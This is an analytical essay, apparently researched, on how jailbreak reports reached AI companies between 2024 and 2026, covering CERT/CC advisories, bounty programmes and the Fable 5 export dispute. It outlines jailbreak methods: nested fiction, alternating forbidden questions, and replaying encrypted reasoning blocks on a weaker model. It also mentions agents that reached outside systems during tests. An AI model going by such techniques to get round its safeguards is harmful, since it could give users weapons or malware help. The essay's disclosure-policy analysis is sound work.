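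On the available evidence, OpenAI bears most of the responsibility. It decided which reports Bugcrowd would accept and where its automatic replies would send people, and it did not answer when BleepingComputer wrote on Kuszmar's behalf. Kuszmar might have got through sooner with a less detailed first message, and CISA could have directed him to CERT/CC. This judgement relies heavily on Kuszmar's account and could change if his messages to OpenAI and any replies became available.

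## Reporting jailbreaks to AI companies from 2025 to December 2026

On 25 April 2025, twelve weeks after its Time Bandit note, CERT/CC published advisory VU#667211 on two more jailbreaks. Kuszmar had reported one, Inception, and Jacob Liddle the other. Kuszmar now had a coordinator that could reach OpenAI, and CERT/CC notified the company on 6 March. Finding out what the companies did with the reports was much harder.

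### Two jailbreaks that worked on many models

In Inception, the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first, where the model acts as though it has no safeguards. In Liddle's jailbreak, the user asks the model how it should not reply to something, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. CERT/CC listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral as vulnerable to Inception, and all of these except Meta AI as vulnerable to Liddle's method. It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought that the number of services affected increased the risk.

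Although CERT/CC is an experienced coordinator, it did not notify all the companies at the same time. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before and X 17 days before, and gave no reason for the later dates. Microsoft is not listed among the seven companies notified, although its Copilot is listed as vulnerable. CERT/CC may have treated OpenAI as the right contact because Copilot used its models.

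CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Its table of companies contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and marks the other six as "Unknown". As with the Time Bandit note, some companies may have replied by another route. But this time CERT/CC did not quote any such replies or name the companies that had made changes, so users of Claude or Gemini could not tell from the advisory whether their service had been changed.

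DeepSeek replied three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. Its staff had concluded that the model had hallucinated, or made up, the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example they received. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives its model.) DeepSeek therefore classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural-level vulnerability, and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

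DeepSeek had a good point about the supposed leak. A model's output exposes confidential information if it contains the model's real instructions, but not if the model made up plausible ones, and DeepSeek could check by comparing the output with the real text. The distinction also affects the repair, because engineers can fix a leak in the surrounding software, but a jailbreak usually calls for more training or better filters.

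DeepSeek's argument did not answer CERT/CC's main concern, which was that users could get instructions for making weapons, drugs and malware. CERT/CC's description of the two jailbreaks does not mention leaked parameters. The argument also did not show that DeepSeek's product was safe. The table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though DeepSeek accepted that the example was a jailbreak and CERT/CC named DeepSeek's model as vulnerable to both.

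CERT/CC took the success of nearly identical wording on so many models as a sign of "systemic weakness". That is compatible with DeepSeek's position if the models shared the weakness because of how companies taught them to refuse, not because of their design. DeepSeek probably classified its flaw correctly, but it was wrong if it meant that this kind of flaw did not matter.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

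In August 2024 Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a whole set of forbidden questions. It offered larger sums in 2025. OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from its original bounty, but it also began paying for some of them that year.

| Programme | What it covered | Top payment | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Eight questions about chemical weapons, put to a test version of Claude with new filters | $20,000 | Anyone |
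| Anthropic's bounty, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI's bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | Approved applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement |

Anthropic's February challenge was the most open of these. It drew 339 participants, and the company paid $55,000 to the four who got through all eight questions. But it lasted only a week and tested a prototype, so it was more an experiment than a way to report flaws in a product.

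OpenAI also raised the top payment in its ordinary security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but that bounty did not cover jailbreaks. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that did not qualify as security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. The new programme still excluded general jailbreaks, and OpenAI said it handled certain types of harmful content through occasional private campaigns.

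These programmes would have helped Kuszmar little. Time Bandit produced material on malware, weapons and nuclear topics, so it fell largely outside OpenAI's biological and chemical campaigns. He would also have had to find the flaw while a campaign was running, be accepted as a participant and agree to keep his findings confidential, which would have ruled out a public advisory like CERT/CC's.

A company can reasonably limit its payments to a narrow range of jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do far more damage than one that produces a crude phishing email, and a company that pays for every bypass might receive thousands of near-duplicates. But it can still accept reports it won't pay for, confirm that someone has read them and say what will happen next. Anthropic had already taken a step in this direction in August 2024, when it invited people outside its bounty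 to email safety problems to a dedicated address. A similar address at OpenAI, with staff who answered it, would have helped Kuszmar more that November than a $25,000 prize.

### A proposal for shared reporting

A broader remedy came from Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), who argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies needed the kind of reporting system that software security already had. They wrote for people who find any sort of flaw in a general-purpose AI system, including bias and privacy problems as well as jailbreaks. They made three proposals:

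- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules of good conduct.
- Companies should run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to punish or sue people who follow those rules, a protection known as a safe harbour.
- A shared coordination centre should pass each report to all the companies and other organisations it concerns.

The broad programme would have helped Kuszmar most, because it would have given him somewhere at OpenAI to report a jailbreak. A safe harbour would have protected him if OpenAI had treated his testing as a breach of its usage policy, though nothing suggests that fear of punishment delayed him.

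The coordination centre would have helped mainly by being easy to find. CERT/CC already did much of this work, but Kuszmar lost weeks before he learned that he could report to it. A centre that specialised in AI might also have a fuller list of contacts, which would make late notices, like the one to X in the Inception case, less likely.

A standard form would have been more useful to outsiders. They could have checked whether OpenAI's mitigation worked if Kuszmar and CERT/CC had recorded the model version, the date of each test and the number of successful attempts. But none of the three proposals would force a company to fix anything, and a safe harbour depends on companies choosing to offer one.

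### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak reported in June 2026 had far greater consequences than Time Bandit. On 12 June, within days of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive covering that model and Mythos 5. The directive cited national security, according to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers worldwide that evening. AI News Digest's *Anthropic Says One Jailbreak Shouldn't Doom a Model* (2026) summarised the company as saying that it had fought the decision and that a single jailbreak should not be enough to doom a model. In a statement quoted in 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, Anthropic said it suspected no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

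Anthropic also disputed an AI hacker's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards using prompts alone, saying that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted a related defence of the model, according to which the prompts at issue worked because they were defensive requests to find, repair and test faulty code, and Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison himself thought non-technical officials had heard so many warnings about AI cyberattacks that they were ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

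The argument about defensive requests is strong if Anthropic meant Fable 5 to answer them, because a model that does what its developer intended has not been jailbroken, even if a government finds the result dangerous. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards that restricted its use in cybersecurity, so a request that looked defensive could still have drawn an answer the safeguards were supposed to block. Deciding which happened requires the prompts, the answers and a clear account of what the safeguards were meant to block. The standard report form that Longpre and colleagues proposed would collect much of this.

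Staff at 0DIN, the bounty programme founded by Mozilla, tried jailbreaks from their catalogue on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain common. Even so, the results support Anthropic in one respect, because if a single working jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, the two Opus models should have been withdrawn before Fable 5. The results do not settle whether Fable 5 was safe to release, since a jailbreak matters more in a more capable model.

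Kuszmar said that no government agency helped him with Time Bandit in 2024. By contrast, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of its release. Such government attention gives finders much more leverage, but it may also make companies more defensive. If admitting to a jailbreak could take a product off the market, a company has a strong reason to argue that the finding is not a jailbreak. Coordinated disclosure works best when the company can acknowledge a flaw early and with little harm to its business.

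### Did companies answer more readily in 2026?

In August 2026, Willison described a jailbreak that researchers had reported to AI companies. These companies often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning by sending it to users in encrypted blocks. The researchers found that all the models in the same family shared an encryption key, so they could give a block from a strong model to the weakest model in the family and jailbreak that one into writing out the hidden text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack. The researchers wrote that all the companies acknowledged their report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

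This flaw was partly a jailbreak and partly an ordinary design mistake, and would count as architectural under DeepSeek's distinction. The shared key gave engineers something specific to change, which may explain why the researchers got a useful repair. The case suggests that companies respond well when a report resembles security problems they already know how to handle.

Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, said in 2026 that OpenAI had sent only an automatic reply to its report until the BBC asked about the matter. OpenAI may have been working on the problem despite sending no other reply, but Mindgard's account closely resembles Flesch's account of reporting the flaw in ChatGPT's crawler. Mindgard is also an established company, so its complaint weakens the idea that OpenAI's trouble with reports in late 2024 affected only individuals.

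The two cases suggest that the new bounties did not ensure that people who reported jailbreaks got an answer. The bounties could pay large sums for some types of flaw, but someone who found another type might still need a reporter's help to reach a person at the company.

### Kuszmar's later warnings about Inception

Kuszmar kept looking for jailbreaks, and his profile on Ghost's *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, a directory of online publications, credits him with two more, 1899 and Severance. On 14 July 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published his article *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), which described several jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models. He called on companies to slow deployment and be more open, and called for large-scale safety research before society becomes more dependent on these systems.

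The opening, as reproduced by AInauten News, describes how Kuszmar and his colleague Matthew Gore-Kormanik were playing Fortnite in autumn 2025 and talking to its Darth Vader character, which told them how to count cards at blackjack and how to produce napalm. When a company builds someone else's model into its product, someone who finds a jailbreak may not know whether to contact the product's maker or the model's maker, a problem that did not arise with Time Bandit, and each company could reasonably refer the report to the other.

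On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a more specific complaint, about Anthropic. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher working with colleagues from CERT/CC's parent institute had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he retried Inception and the same prompts still worked. He also said Anthropic had not answered his messages. The site links to the IEEE Spectrum article as the researcher's own, so he is evidently Kuszmar.

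The claim is second-hand and rests on Kuszmar's own test. The article's byline is "newsbot", which suggests that software wrote or compiled it. The claim is plausible, though, because 0DIN found that dozens of known jailbreaks could still work on a recent Claude model, and Anthropic does not claim perfect resistance. It is best treated as a credible allegation until Anthropic gives its side or someone else repeats the test.

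If it is true, "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on its model at the time, then lost the protection when it released a new one. It may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, as OpenAI probably did with Time Bandit. Or its staff may simply have closed the report. Kuszmar argued that even the most basic blacklist would have caught the repeated prompts. Blocking exact wording is weak protection, because a user can change a few words. But his complaint suggests an easier and more useful step for any company, which is to keep the prompts that people report and run them again on each new model.

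Kuszmar also connected the unanswered reports with incidents in which Claude agents had entered outside computer systems. If he meant the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the connection is weak. They happened during cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such tests, so nobody needed Inception to bypass them.
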